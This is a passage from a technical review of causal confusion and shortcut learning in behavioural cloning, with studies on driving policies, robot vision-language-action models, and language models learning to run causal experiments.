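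All the long-history policies in the main comparison were already trained to predict past actions, and some still failed. When the researchers removed this past-token prediction, performance did not consistently get worse. Torne and colleagues had frozen the image encoder to save computation, and this seemed to account for some of the success they had credited to past-token prediction. But Sobol Mark and colleagues found that freezing the encoder lowered the score on the password task from 55.5% to 43.5%, so its effect probably depends on the task and network.

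When data were scarce, Agarwal and colleagues got better results by varying the length of the history during training. In three tasks, this made long-history policies perform as well as the best short-history ones. Each result comes from one training run, and for the simulated tasks the researchers reported the most successful of several saved versions. Small differences between policies may therefore be due to chance.

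Long histories can still hurt performance when a task doesn't need them. *Gated Memory Policy* (2026) reports that longer histories lowered success on standard manipulation tasks, and that a learned gate largely avoided this by switching memory off when it wasn't useful.

### Separating the explanations

In one of the tasks that Agarwal and colleagues studied with little data, policies with longer histories had lower held-out error but succeeded less often. Copying would produce this pattern, but so would poor coverage, because held-out demonstrations contain only the expert's histories. Researchers have to change the data or the history to tell the two apart.

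Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, removed the limit on data. They wrote a script that imitates the smooth, varied movements of human operators and generates up to 200,000 simulation steps per second, so training never has to reuse a demonstration. Policies that saw the last 24 states as well as the current one predicted the script's actions better but could perform worse in rollouts. Overfitting to a small dataset can't explain this, but poor coverage still can, because even unlimited demonstrations contain only the histories that the script produces, not those that the learner's mistakes lead to. Park and Levine offer copying and the larger input space as possible explanations and don't choose between them.

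The most direct evidence comes from *MOON* (2026), which studies four policies that follow written directions through simulated buildings. The researchers stopped each policy as soon as it had strayed more than two meters from the route, then let it continue from the same spot with and without its visual history. Erasing the history, an intervention in the causal sense, raised the success rate from 13.7% to 28.6%. When the policy was still on the route, erasing the history lowered the success rate from 76.0% to 48.3%.

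The policies at first appeared to be copying their previous actions. When they had just stepped forward and left the route, they continued without turning in 48% of cases. An expert in the same positions did so in 2% of cases, and the policies did so in 11% when their history was removed.

Further tests made it less likely that the policy was simply copying its last action. At points ten or more steps after the mistake, keeping the full history lowered success by 13.2 percentage points compared with erasing it. The drop was still 13.0 points when the old frames were put in random order and 12.5 when they were replaced with frames from another scene. Even a history made of copies of the current frame lowered success by 8.7 points, and one made of noise lowered it by 7.7. Neither of these last two histories shows the robot moving forward, so a policy could not have read its last action from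 them.

The harm also grew with the length of the history, from 3.5 points with two steps to 13.2 with the full history. The researchers suggest that the policies respond more to the presence and length of the history than to its content. In expert demonstrations, a long history always comes from a run that has gone well so far, so its length could act as a nuisance variable, which would be causal confusion but not the copycat problem.

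Erasing the history helps only if the robot can detect that it is lost. *MOON* trains a small additional network to detect this and a second to find the way back. Together they raised the success rate by 5.2 points on one standard test and 6.0 on another. Erasing the history equally often but at random moments made the robot do worse than not erasing it at all.

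## Evidence from driving systems and large robot datasets

De Haan and colleagues put the digit in the corner of *Pong* because they expected it to mislead the policy. Misleading inputs can also occur naturally. A car's speed reflects what the driver did a moment ago, and a camera angle can reveal which laboratory made a recording. Studies of natural inputs are more realistic than studies of planted ones, but it is often harder to tell why a policy failed.

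### Cars that receive their own past motion

In *Off-Road Obstacle Avoidance through End-to-End Learning* (2005), Muller, Ben and colleagues trained a 50-centimeter truck to avoid obstacles by copying a human driver's steering. The network received one pair of low-resolution images from the truck's two cameras, and no earlier frames. De Haan and colleagues later cited this project and the next two as early signs that adding history makes cloned driving worse.

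*ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018), from Waymo, trained a network on 30 million examples of real driving, equal to about 60 days at the wheel. The network took in overhead drawings of the road, the traffic lights and the other road users, along with a trail of dots marking the car's recent positions, and predicted the path the car should follow next. The paper warns that such a network can extrapolate the trail instead of learning why the driver acted. For example, it might learn to stop at a stop sign only if the trail shows that the car is already slowing down. The trail always shows this in recordings because the driver has begun to brake. When the network drives, nobody has begun to brake for it, so the car never stops.

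As a remedy, they erased the trail, except for the current position, in half of the training examples, so the network had to find other clues there. This doesn't entirely remove the problem, because the most accurate prediction for the other half still uses the trail. A flexible enough network could learn one rule for drawings with a trail and another for drawings without one.

With plain imitation, the car sometimes got stuck behind a vehicle parked on a narrow street, or drove into it. Bansal and colleagues therefore altered some recorded paths, moving the car by up to half a meter and turning it by up to 60 degrees partway along. They then fitted a smooth path back to the original. They also added penalties for collisions and for leaving the road. The final system drove a real car through turns, stop signs and traffic lights, but because it combined several changes, its success doesn't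 show how much erasing the trail contributed.

The clearest comparison of driving with and without history comes from *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (2019). Wang, Devin and colleagues cloned the built-in driver of the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* from 2.5 million frames. Their policy received the view through the windshield and an overhead drawing of nearby cars and pedestrians. In some versions, the drawing also showed where the policy's own car had just been. They tested each policy in eight new places, with ten runs of about ten minutes in each. If the car got stuck or stood still for 30 seconds, the game's driver took over, which counted as an intervention.

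| Overhead drawing | Past positions shown | Held-out loss | Average distance between interventions | Interventions per 100 m | Collisions per 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of travel at top | No | 0.989 | 269 | 1.30 | 3.38 |
| Direction of travel at top | Yes | 0.834 | 145 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| North at top | No | 0.969 | 236 | 1.70 | 2.46 |
| North at top | Yes | 0.853 | 97 | 2.56 | 6.60 |

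When the direction of travel was at the top of the drawing, adding history improved prediction, but the car drove only about half as far between interventions and had almost twice as many collisions. Collisions rose from 3.38 without history to 6.49 with it, though the results varied widely, with spreads of 2.55 and 5.72. But the same pattern appeared with both kinds of drawing, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

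Wang and colleagues blamed overfitting to the expert's data, but ordinary overfitting would have worsened held-out predictions, and history improved them. De Haan and colleagues considered the result strong evidence of causal confusion, and another of Wang's tests supports this reading. Adding a road map also reduced the distance the car drove between interventions, but it slightly worsened the held-out loss, so only history combined better prediction with worse driving.

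Even so, the comparison doesn't show how the policy used the past positions. It may have extended its current path. But a cloned policy's past positions are probably also less regular than the expert's, and this unfamiliar input could cause errors even in a network that hadn't learned to extend its path. Changing the past positions given to the policy during a rollout, as *MOON* later did with the visual history of navigation policies, could help separate these explanations.

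### Cars that stop and do not restart

A policy can also infer the driver's last action from the car's speed. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) trained policies in the CARLA simulator. The policies received one camera image, the current speed and a navigation command such as "turn left at the next junction," and some of the cars stopped and never started again.

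They called this the *inertia problem*. In the recordings, a stationary car nearly always remains stationary at the next moment, so zero speed predicts no acceleration very well. Unlike the dashboard light, speed is a legitimate cause of the next action as well as a result of earlier ones, so engineers can't simply mask it.

The researchers trained policies on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving. With more data, a larger share of trips failed because the car stood still, and most of the best results came from policies trained on only 10 hours. All the recordings came from one simulated town, so the extra hours added mostly ordinary driving and relatively few new situations. This fits the earlier argument that more demonstrations of the same kind need not weaken a misleading correlation.

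A trip counted as an inertia failure if the car stood still without using the throttle for at least eight seconds before time ran out. This definition could include a car that mistook a green light for a red one, even if the car didn't rely on its speed. Training was unstable. In dense traffic, of two policies that differed only in their random seed, one hit other vehicles more often and the other stopped too much.

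Codevilla and colleagues reduced the problem by training the network to estimate the car's speed from the image as well as to choose an action. This makes the network more likely to detect visual signs of how fast the car should be going, such as free space, bends and traffic lights. In a new town with new weather, this training raised the share of successful trips from 66% to 90% on empty roads, 54% to 56% in regular traffic, and 13% to 24% in dense traffic, though some cars still failed to restart.

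*Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) warns that speeding the car up to avoid inertia may cause collisions, and proposes selecting the causes of the driver's action to address both problems together. Inertia was still a research topic two years later, when *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) described a related mismatch between prediction and driving. The mismatch is worst in policies that receive the car's own speed or earlier commands as input. Part of the explanation is that each additional input makes the recordings cover a smaller share of the possible input combinations.

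In 2025, GABRIL still improved on plain cloning in CARLA. These simulator studies show that the problem can arise from ordinary driving inputs, but not how often it affects cars on public roads, whose software may combine cloning with many safeguards.

### Robot datasets that tie the viewpoint to the task

Robot arms can fail similarly for a different reason. Many use *vision-language-action models*, policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers often train these models on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot recordings from many separate projects. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) used a simulator to test three policies trained on this collection. They instructed each policy to put a spoon on a towel, a task from the part of the collection called Bridge. All three consistently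 tried to pick up a Coke can instead, a task that occurs only in another part, called RT-1.

To find out why, Xing and colleagues examined 27 of the smaller datasets in the collection. They used pretrained networks to turn the first image of each recording into a list of numbers, scaled to length 1, and measured the diversity of a dataset as

$$S = \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{-t\|u-v\|^2}\bigr]}$$

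where $u$ and $v$ are two images drawn at random and $t$ sets how close they must be to count as similar. If all the images are identical, $S$ is 1. If there are $k$ equally common and very different images, $S$ is about $k$, because two random draws match once in $k$ times.

Every robot dataset was much less diverse than common image datasets. Even DROID, a recent dataset designed for variety, was less diverse by several orders of magnitude. The robot datasets also formed separate clusters with little overlap. Most contained fewer than ten tasks, and only 165 of the 182,158 tasks across all of them appeared in more than one dataset.

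A policy can therefore often guess the task from the look of the scene without reading the instruction. Xing and colleagues call this *shortcut learning*, a broader term for relying on features that are irrelevant to the task. They measure the opportunity for it with the *normalized mutual information* between the task $u$ and the viewpoint $v$:

$$\bar I(u,v) = \frac{2I(u,v)}{H(u)+H(v)}$$

This is 0 if the two are independent and 1 if each determines the other. Suppose two laboratories contribute equally to a dataset and have no tasks or viewpoints in common. Suppose also that within each laboratory, the choice of task is independent of the viewpoint. The viewpoint then reveals which laboratory made the recording, which is one bit of information, and tells us nothing more about the task. So $I(u,v) = 1$. The entropy of the task is one bit for the laboratory plus the average entropy within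 the two laboratories, and the same is true of the viewpoint. Putting these into the definition gives

$$\bar I(u,v) = \frac{4}{C+4}, \qquad C = H(u_1)+H(u_2)+H(v_1)+H(v_2)$$

where the subscripts stand for the two laboratories. If each laboratory has one task and one viewpoint, $C = 0$ and the result is 1. If each has four tasks and four viewpoints, all equally common, each entropy is two bits, so $C = 8$ and the result is $4/12 \approx 0.33$.

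The viewpoint still provides one bit of information about the laboratory, even though the figure falls from 1 to 0.33. When each laboratory has only one task, the policy can reach zero loss without using the instruction, but when each has four, it needs the instruction to choose among them.

Sharing tasks between laboratories also weakens the link. Suppose each laboratory has one viewpoint and spends half its time on its own task and half on a third task common to both. The normalized mutual information is then 0.4 instead of 1. Xing and colleagues give a general upper bound,

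$$\bar I(u,v) \le \frac{4 - C_{\text{shared}}}{C + 4 - C_{\text{shared}}}$$

where $C_{\text{shared}}$ adds up, over both laboratories and both variables, the share of recordings whose value also occurs in the other laboratory. In this example $C = 2$ and $C_{\text{shared}} = 1$, so the bound is 0.6.

But the bound also requires the laboratories to use the shared values equally often. Suppose two laboratories have the same two tasks and the same two viewpoints. The first uses task 1 in 90% of its recordings and, independently, viewpoint 1 in 90%. The second uses each in 10%. Everything is shared, so $C_{\text{shared}} = 4$ and the bound is zero, but the true value is 0.32. Giving every laboratory the same objects and cameras is therefore not enough if each strongly favors some of them.

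### Why the policy follows the picture

The formula shows that the viewpoint can predict the task, but the instruction predicts it at least as well. Xing and colleagues suggest that networks rely on the viewpoint more than the instruction because images differ more between laboratories than instructions do. They support this with a linear model, in which training initially changes the weight on each input in proportion to how strongly that input varies with the action.

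A small example shows how this can produce the mistake with the spoon. Let the correct output be $+1$ for moving the spoon and $-1$ for grasping the can. The viewpoint input is $+3$ in the spoon recordings and $-3$ in the can recordings, while the instruction input is $+1$ or $-1$. A policy that used only the instruction would be perfect. But gradient descent on squared error, starting with both weights at zero, ends with a weight of 0.3 on the viewpoint and 0.1 on the instruction. This is also perfect on the recordings, since $0.3 \times 3 + 0.1 \times 1 = 1$. If we now ask for the spoon from the can's viewpoint, the output is

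$$0.3 \times (-3) + 0.1 \times 1 = -0.8$$

and the policy goes for the can. Real networks are not linear, so this is a plausible explanation rather than a demonstrated one. Xing and colleagues say that they have not identified which specific correlations the policies trained on Open X-Embodiment use.

### Correlations from data collection and from acting

The viewpoint and the brake light both correlate with the expert's action without causing it, but they do so for different reasons. The learner's own actions can break the brake light's correlation, even on the same road and in the same weather. The viewpoint depends on where someone put the camera:

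$$\text{viewpoint} \leftarrow \text{laboratory} \rightarrow \text{task} \rightarrow \text{action}$$

The robot's actions during a rollout don't change which laboratory it is in. A policy that relies on the viewpoint may work in every setup from its training data and fail only when asked to do a familiar task from another laboratory's viewpoint, so rollouts in the original laboratories would not reveal the problem. The failure is also less like compounding error, because the policy can choose the wrong task at the start and then carry it out competently.

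Breaking the two kinds of correlation requires different data. DAgger helps with the brake light, but running it only in the original laboratories would keep the same pairs of viewpoints and tasks and leave the shortcut intact. Ordinary demonstrations are enough to break that link between task and viewpoint if the collectors mix the two. In driving, hiring more drivers or filming more towns would not stop a car's past motion from predicting its next action.

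The viewpoint problem also differs from hidden confounding. The instruction specifies which task the expert was performing, so the learner is not missing information like the tail light in the highway example. But some combinations of viewpoint and instruction never occur in the training data, so the training loss does not constrain what the learner does in those cases. This resembles the original brake-light example, in which a pedestrian and a lit brake light always appeared together.

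### Tests that swap viewpoints and tasks

Researchers can test for this shortcut by pairing the tasks and viewpoints from training in new ways. This test gives better evidence than a general drop in success because neither the task nor the viewpoint is new to the model, and the shortcut would cause a specific mistake.

Xing and colleagues did this in LIBERO, a simulated environment where a robot arm has to put a bowl on a red plate. In half of the training data, the bowl started in one set of positions and the camera filmed from one range of angles. The other half used different positions and angles. For the test, the researchers swapped the angles. People watched videos of the runs and scored each one 1 if the robot clearly performed the task associated with the viewpoint, 0.5 if its behavior was ambiguous, and 0 if it tried to follow the instruction. The average score is the *degree of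 shortcut learning*.

They tested a diffusion policy without language input and two vision-language-action models, MiniVLA and π0, the latter already trained on large robot datasets. A wider range of viewpoints in each half, or a smaller gap between the two ranges, reduced the shortcut in all three policies and raised their success rate on the swapped tasks from zero. The shortcut usually faded before the success rate improved, so a policy could stop doing the wrong task before it learned to do the right one. Adding more bowl positions helped both models that received instructions but not the diffusion policy. The researchers chose the range of viewpoints to capture the change from failure to success, so the tests show the direction of each factor's effect but not how large it would be in other datasets.

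More variety can also do harm. When the researchers raised the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint, the viewpoint identified the exact task, and MiniVLA's success on swapped tasks fell to zero. This kind of correlation can also arise by accident within one laboratory. In one part of Open X-Embodiment, people moving behind the robot changed the background at the same times as the task changed.

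Xing and colleagues repeated the test with a real robot arm and two cameras. They fine-tuned π0 on 20 demonstrations of moving a tissue bag, all filmed from the left, and 20 of moving a snack bag, all filmed from the right. Both bags were on the table in every demonstration. They then tried two remedies. One added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both sides. The other used an image-generating model to recreate each recording from the other camera's viewpoint.

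| Training data | Degree of shortcut learning | Success with swapped viewpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| With a third object filmed from both sides | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| With generated images from the other side | 0.15 | 0.55 |

The third object is the more surprising success because it supplied neither of the missing combinations. The robot still had no left-camera demonstration of moving the snack bag. But images from the left camera were now paired with two different instructions, so the policy had to use the instruction to predict the action. With only ten trials per condition, the exact figures are uncertain.

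Digitally swapping objects between recordings also lowered the degree of shortcut learning, from 0.80 to 0.25 on the real robot but only from 1.0 to 0.68 in the simulator. Xing and colleagues did not test any of these methods on the full Open X-Embodiment collection. They note that developers of some recent robot policies largely avoid the collection in favor of more controlled data. This fits their diagnosis, though those policies differ in many other ways.

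In 2026 the problem still appeared in newly trained models. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, ran a similar LIBERO test with a method called DILL. DILL first trains an encoder to give nearly the same representation to pairs of video clips that show the same movement but differ in viewpoint, background, camera or image quality. The policy then learns to predict both the expert's actions and the encoder's representation of the next moments of the task. DILL also discourages the policy from encoding appearance in its representation of the current image.

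| Policy | Success with swapped viewpoints | Degree of shortcut learning |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Predicts ordinary features of future frames | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| Predicts features trained to ignore appearance | 0.44 | 0.06 |
| Full DILL | 0.58 | 0.05 |

The two middle rows used the same network design and the same extra data, so the improvement between them came from what the policy had to predict. Predicting the future was not enough by itself, and in a test on a real robot it wasn't necessary. A version that predicted the appearance-free features of the present followed 83.3% of commands with swapped viewpoints, compared with 80.2% for DILL and 29.7% for plain cloning.

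DILL works because people decided in advance that viewpoint and background should not affect the action. Changing them in a video while keeping the movement the same is an intervention, and the recordings do not contain the causal knowledge needed to choose what to change. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address misleading patterns in the layout of objects, the wording of instructions or the habits of demonstrators. They also warn that a background can be irrelevant to one task and important to another.

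### Unfamiliar objects on the table

Other studies change which objects are on the table. Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models*, fine-tuned four large robot models on eight simulated tasks, with 500 demonstrations of each. They then added three to five irrelevant objects of random materials. Their remedy trains the policy to direct its attention to the robot and the objects that matter, using masks from a separate network. The table gives success rates on a coffee-making task:

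| Model | Familiar scene | With irrelevant objects | With irrelevant objects, after attention training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 0.88 | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| OpenVLA | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| π0.5 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.85 |
| Motus | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.88 |

Sun and colleagues attribute the drop to shortcut learning, since fine-tuning rewards the right action regardless of which part of the image the policy used. As evidence, they report that π0.5's attention overlapped little with the relevant parts of the image in familiar scenes, scoring 0.170 where 1 is perfect agreement. But the policy usually succeeded in those scenes, and its score with irrelevant objects was almost the same, at 0.159. Poor overlap therefore doesn't by itself explain why the policy failed in one case and not the other. The new objects could also have disrupted the network simply because it had never seen them.

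When Chen and colleagues removed six unchanging cubes from the table, ACT seems to have failed more because the cleared table was unfamiliar than because it relied on those particular cubes. In the same experiment, ACT succeeded in only 34% of runs on the cleared table after training on scenes that always contained six extra cubes in varying positions and colors. Varying the cubes this way should have helped more if reliance on particular cubes had been the main problem. Training on emptier tables helped most, with ACT succeeding in 91% of runs when the number of cubes in training varied evenly from one to six.

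The original ACT still touched the target cube in 87% of runs without the extra cubes, but it lifted the cube in 54% and completed the transfer in 23%. It could usually find the right object but often failed to handle it. A policy that had mistaken another object for the target would more likely have failed to touch the cube at all.

*What Matters, When?* (Chavan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports that pattern when look-alikes were added instead. ACT was trained on 100 demonstrations in which a robot put an object into a container, with nothing else in the scene. It succeeded in 99.7% of runs under the same conditions. With three other objects of the target's color on the table, it picked up the correct object in only 39.2% of runs. Once it had done so, it lifted the object 93.8% of the time and then placed it correctly 95.5% of the time. With two added containers similar in shape to the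 correct one, it picked up the object in 97.5% of runs but, after lifting it, put it in the correct container only about a third of the time.

The policy could still carry out the movements but could not reliably pick the right object or container. In the training scenes, "reach for the object of this color" and "reach for this object" led to the same movements, so the demonstrations could not show which rule the expert was following. With look-alikes for both the object and the container, the success rate fell to 14.0%. Pasting pictures of other objects into the training images raised it to 64.0% without any new demonstrations.

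Chavan and colleagues raised the figure to 88.5% by also training the policy's attention and giving it cropped pictures of the correct object and container. On a real robot, this version succeeded in 12 of 20 trials with look-alikes, while the original policy failed in all 20. In separate tests, the researchers replaced the picture of the target with one of another object in the scene. The policy then chose a wrong object in 35% to 91% of runs, depending on the test, compared with at most 1% before, so the cropped picture influenced which object the robot reached for.

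## Experiments on sequence and language models trained by cloning

Recordings of ordinary driving can't show whether a dashboard lamp is a brake indicator or a collision warning, but a mechanic can find out by switching the lamp on and watching whether the driver brakes. The expert in a cloning dataset could be the mechanic instead of the driver, and a model trained on recordings of the mechanic might learn to test lamps in cars it has never seen.

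*Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses* (Kosoy, Chan and colleagues, 2022) used a virtual "blicket detector", a machine from developmental psychology that lights up when someone puts the right objects, or *blickets*, on it. Some detectors need one blicket and others need two. The player tries out combinations and then says which objects are blickets, for a reward of up to 3. Plain cloning did very poorly, because the same objects on the machine call for different actions depending on how the detector works, and a policy that sees only the current observation cannot know that. A *decision transformer*, which learns from whole sequences of actions and rewards, averaged 0.16 after training on random play, but 2.37 when the researchers forced 15 steps of exploration before the questions. The demonstrators were random players or reinforcement-learning agents that explored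 too little, so neither model had a good experimenter to copy.

### An expert that experiments first

In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a learner with memory to imitate an expert that experiments well. Each episode has a new system of five numerical variables, A to E, linked by a random causal graph. For five steps, a scripted expert sets one variable after another to 4 or −4 and observes the effect on the others. The simulator then selects a variable, and the expert takes the action that raises it most.

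The learner was a transformer trained by plain behavioral cloning, and it could remember the whole episode. Its inputs included the previous intervention, which it needed to identify which change had produced the result it observed. In the *Pong* experiments, by contrast, the previous action was a nuisance variable.

In the training graphs, D never influenced E, directly or through other variables, though a common cause could make the two correlated. This left 1,277 possible graphs. In the test graphs, E depended mainly on D, and the best action was to set either D or one of D's causes. The network had separate inputs and outputs for each variable, so its design did not build in the fact that D could affect E just as A or B could. The recordings contained no case in which changing D changed E. Even so, the learner earned close to the highest possible reward when it acted for itself in the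 test graphs.

Cruder strategies could also earn some of that reward. One repeats whichever experiment gave the goal variable its highest value. Another picks the experiment that changed the goal most, and reverses its sign if the change was downward. To see where both fail, suppose D affects C and C affects E, each with a strength of 1.5, and ignore the noise. As in the simulator, any negative result shrinks to a fifth of its size. Suppose the learner has tried these two experiments:

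| Action | C | E |
|---|---|---|
| Set C to 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Set D to −4 | −1.2 | −0.36 |
| Set D to 4 (not tried) | 6 | 9 |

Both strategies set C to 4 and get 6. The best action is to set D to 4, which the learner can work out only by combining the two results and allowing for the shrinkage.

Two other strategies used correlations, fitting regressions to predict the goal from the other variables, either one at a time or all together, and acting on the variable with the largest slope. The learner's choices matched the optimal ones significantly more often than they matched those of any of the four strategies. This is better evidence than the reward alone, though the margin was smaller when every relationship was linear and the simple strategies were more often right.

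The learner needed the experiments during the test to do well. When Lampinen and colleagues replaced them with passive observation in both training and testing, performance fell sharply, even on graphs of the kind used in training. The learner also needed varied demonstrations. With 428 training graphs instead of 1,277, it did worse on new graphs, and with 195 it did poorly and overfitted.

The learner could also adapt its experiments to new sets of variables. In a version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered, and the expert tested only those. When the cue marked a set of five that had never appeared in training, the learner usually tested each of the five once and none of the others.

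### Why the training objective allows this

These results don't contradict the earlier argument about the training objective, because the recordings contain interventions. Suppose half of the cars in a garage have brake indicators and half have collision warnings, and ordinary driving looks the same in both. The mechanic switches the lamp on three times in every car, notes whether the driver brakes, and then labels the lamp. With the earlier figures, the driver brakes on 20% of these occasions if the lamp is an indicator and on 90% if it is a warning. If the driver brakes all three times, the odds of a warning are

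$$\left(\frac{0.9}{0.2}\right)^3 \approx 91 \text{ to } 1$$

A clone that minimizes log loss on the mechanic's labels has to use these results, because nothing else in the recording distinguishes the two kinds of car. In a new car, the clone can switch the lamp on three times and then label the car correctly.

In the simulator, let $h$ be the record of experiments and results, $g$ the goal and $G$ the causal graph. If the expert chooses the final action from the graph and the goal, the best prediction of that action is

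$$P(a \mid h, g) = \sum_G P(G \mid h)\,P(a \mid G, g)$$

Passive observations alone could leave $P(G \mid h)$ spread over several graphs that fit equally well, but the results of interventions can narrow it to one. The learner can also use its own experiments as evidence in the same way as the expert's. The expert runs the same kind of tests whatever the graph, so its choice of test carries no information about the graph, and the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues describe does not arise.

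Finding causes in this way is different from representing why the expert acted. A policy that brakes for pedestrians and ignores the brake light responds to the same thing as the driver, but it cannot find out what an unfamiliar lamp does. The mechanic's clone can find out, but it may switch the lamp on only because the mechanic always did, without representing the test's purpose.

The clone may even carry out the tests but ignore their results. If every car with a collision warning in the recordings happened to be red, the color would predict the label at least as well as the driver's braking. Such a shortcut is unlikely for the link from D to E in the test graphs, since only the learner's own experiments pointed to D. But the results on those graphs don't show that a cloned experimenter would ignore a brake light or a digit in the corner of the screen.

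Lampinen and colleagues say that confounding remains a challenge for passive learners. They also note that their graphs were small and had no cycles, and that the learner had few experiments to choose from. They expect models that also train by interacting with an environment to develop more robust strategies.

### What explanations add

In a second set of tasks, the learner saw images of objects that differed in color, shape and texture. One of these properties determined the reward in each episode, and the learner had to pick the object that was unique in that property. In the first three trials, it had a magic wand that could change the objects' properties. For example, it could give one object a unique color, pick that object up, and see whether this earned a reward. The final trial had no wand, and each object was unique in a different property.

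Cloned policies solved these tasks when features appeared in new combinations. They also handled a harder arrangement, in which they could test a property only by changing one object to make another unique. At most two of the three properties required this kind of test in training, but all three did in the final evaluation.

During training, the simulator supplied explanations, such as a sentence stating that shape was the property that mattered, and the network had to predict both these explanations and the expert's actions. The policies learned much less well without the explanations.

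Explanations also helped when the recordings were ambiguous. In another version of the task, without experiments, the rewarded object was always unique in color, shape and texture, so the expert's choices did not show which property mattered. When each property was later unique to a different object, policies trained to predict explanations about shape chose the object with the unique shape, and those trained on explanations about texture chose the one with the unique texture. Here whoever wrote the explanations supplied the information about the reason for the choice, as the eye tracker did in GABRIL.

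Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model from 2022 trained only to predict the next token. They described the wand task in words and put four complete episodes in the prompt. Only two of the three properties earned a reward in these examples, while the third earned the reward in the new episode. Chinchilla could find and use the third property only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning.

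This success depended on the details of the examples. The researchers sampled ten prompts for each condition and kept the one that worked best on the two familiar properties. The examples also tested color, shape and texture in a fixed order, even after finding the answer. When the examples instead stopped at the answer and texture was the new property, none of them tested texture, and performance on texture dropped drastically. Chinchilla could apply a test it had seen to a new case, but was much worse at extending the procedure to a property that the examples never tested.

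### Later tests with stronger language models

Current language models are far more capable than Chinchilla, but many were also trained with reinforcement learning, so their successes are no longer evidence of what cloning alone can teach. Researchers can still test whether imitation improves how a model experiments.

Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, began with a game in which a model must guess a hidden rule about three numbers, such as that all three are prime. Each turn, the model states a guess, proposes three numbers, and is told whether they fit the rule. Most models mainly proposed numbers that fitted their current guess, so they could keep a wrong guess for many turns if it was too narrow. They did better when instructed to make each test the opposite of the last one in some respect.

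The researchers then trained models to imitate the tests the models had proposed under this instruction, but left the instruction out of the input. They checked whether the habit carried over to a text version of the blicket detector. The success rate of Qwen3-32B, an open model, rose from 57% to 77%. A smaller version with 8 billion parameters went from 32% to 34%, which could be chance. Adding the instruction to the larger model's prompt worked better, with a success rate of 86%. Imitation therefore taught the larger model a way of testing that it could use in a new task, although its earlier training had already given it much of the ability it needed.

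*Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) sets a task similar to the one with variables A to E. A model has to find the direct causes of an outcome by requesting observations and experiments within a limited budget. The variables have random names so that background knowledge can't help. Finding direct causes requires *controlled* experiments, which change one variable and hold the others fixed. In the example above, D affects E only through C, so an experiment that sets D but leaves C free would make D look like a direct cause of E. Lampinen's expert never needed to hold other variables fixed, because raising E depends only on the total effect.

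In a comparison of six models, two ran about ten controlled experiments per task and the other four ran at most one. With a five-step procedure for experimenting added to the prompt, three models that had run none ran between 2.7 and 4.5 per task. They then found exactly the right causes in 87%, 73% and 40% of tasks. Even with the procedure, they did worse than GPT-6 Astra, which ran controlled experiments without being told to and found exactly the right causes in every task.

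Liu and colleagues attribute 94.5% of errors to poor experiments and the rest to misreading the results. Their scoring method makes a high figure likely because a model that never tests a variable has no results to misread. A more direct comparison also supports the view that poor experiments cause most errors. When the researchers supplied data from controlled experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right causes in 14 of 15 tasks, compared with 9 when the data came from experiments that let the other variables vary.

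Models also infer some causal structures more easily than others. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) describes work from the previous year in which language-model agents reliably worked out detectors that any one blicket could activate, but failed on those that required a combination of blickets.

### Learning from actions the expert did not take

Good demonstrations of experimenting are rare. Most recordings of people using websites show only the actions that worked. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang and colleagues have the learner collect the outcomes of other actions. At each observation $x$ in the expert's recordings, the learner proposes several alternative actions, carries out each one, and records the observation that follows. This needs no rewards and, unlike DAgger or on-policy distillation, no further answers from an expert.

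They use the outcomes in two ways. In *implicit world modeling*, the model learns to predict the result $x'$ of an alternative action $a'$ by minimizing

$$-\sum \log p_\theta(x' \mid x, a')$$

One such result might be the error message that follows an invalid date. The same network then trains on the expert's actions as usual, so what it has learned about the environment can influence its choices.

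In *self-reflection*, the model compares the result of the expert's action $a$ with the result of an alternative and writes an explanation $c$ of why the expert's action was better. It then trains to produce both the explanation and the action:

$$-\sum \log p_\theta(c, a \mid x)$$

Suppose the expert clicks on a blue shirt for \$15, and the alternative is a red one for \$30. The explanation might be that the red shirt exceeds the shopper's \$20 budget. This connects the click to a reason that also applies to other products. But the model is given the expert's action before it writes the explanation, so the reason may not be the one the expert had.

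The table shows success rates for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters:

| Task | Plain cloning | World modeling | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks in text (ALFWorld) | 80.5% | 85.9% | 85.2% |
| Science tasks in text (ScienceWorld) | 54.7% | 57.0% | 68.0% |
| Travel planning (TravelPlanner) | 17.2% | 25.0% | 32.2% |
| Online shopping (WebShop) | 47.3% | 58.6% | 58.2% |
| General web tasks (WebArena-Lite) | 4.9% | 8.5% | 8.5% |

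World modeling and self-reflection both beat plain cloning in all eight environments and with all three models, by between 0.6 and 18.4 points. On household tasks unlike those in training, the Llama model's success rate also rose, from 63.3% to 78.1% with world modeling and 72.7% with self-reflection. In the shopping task, an eighth of the demonstrations was enough to outperform cloning on the full set.

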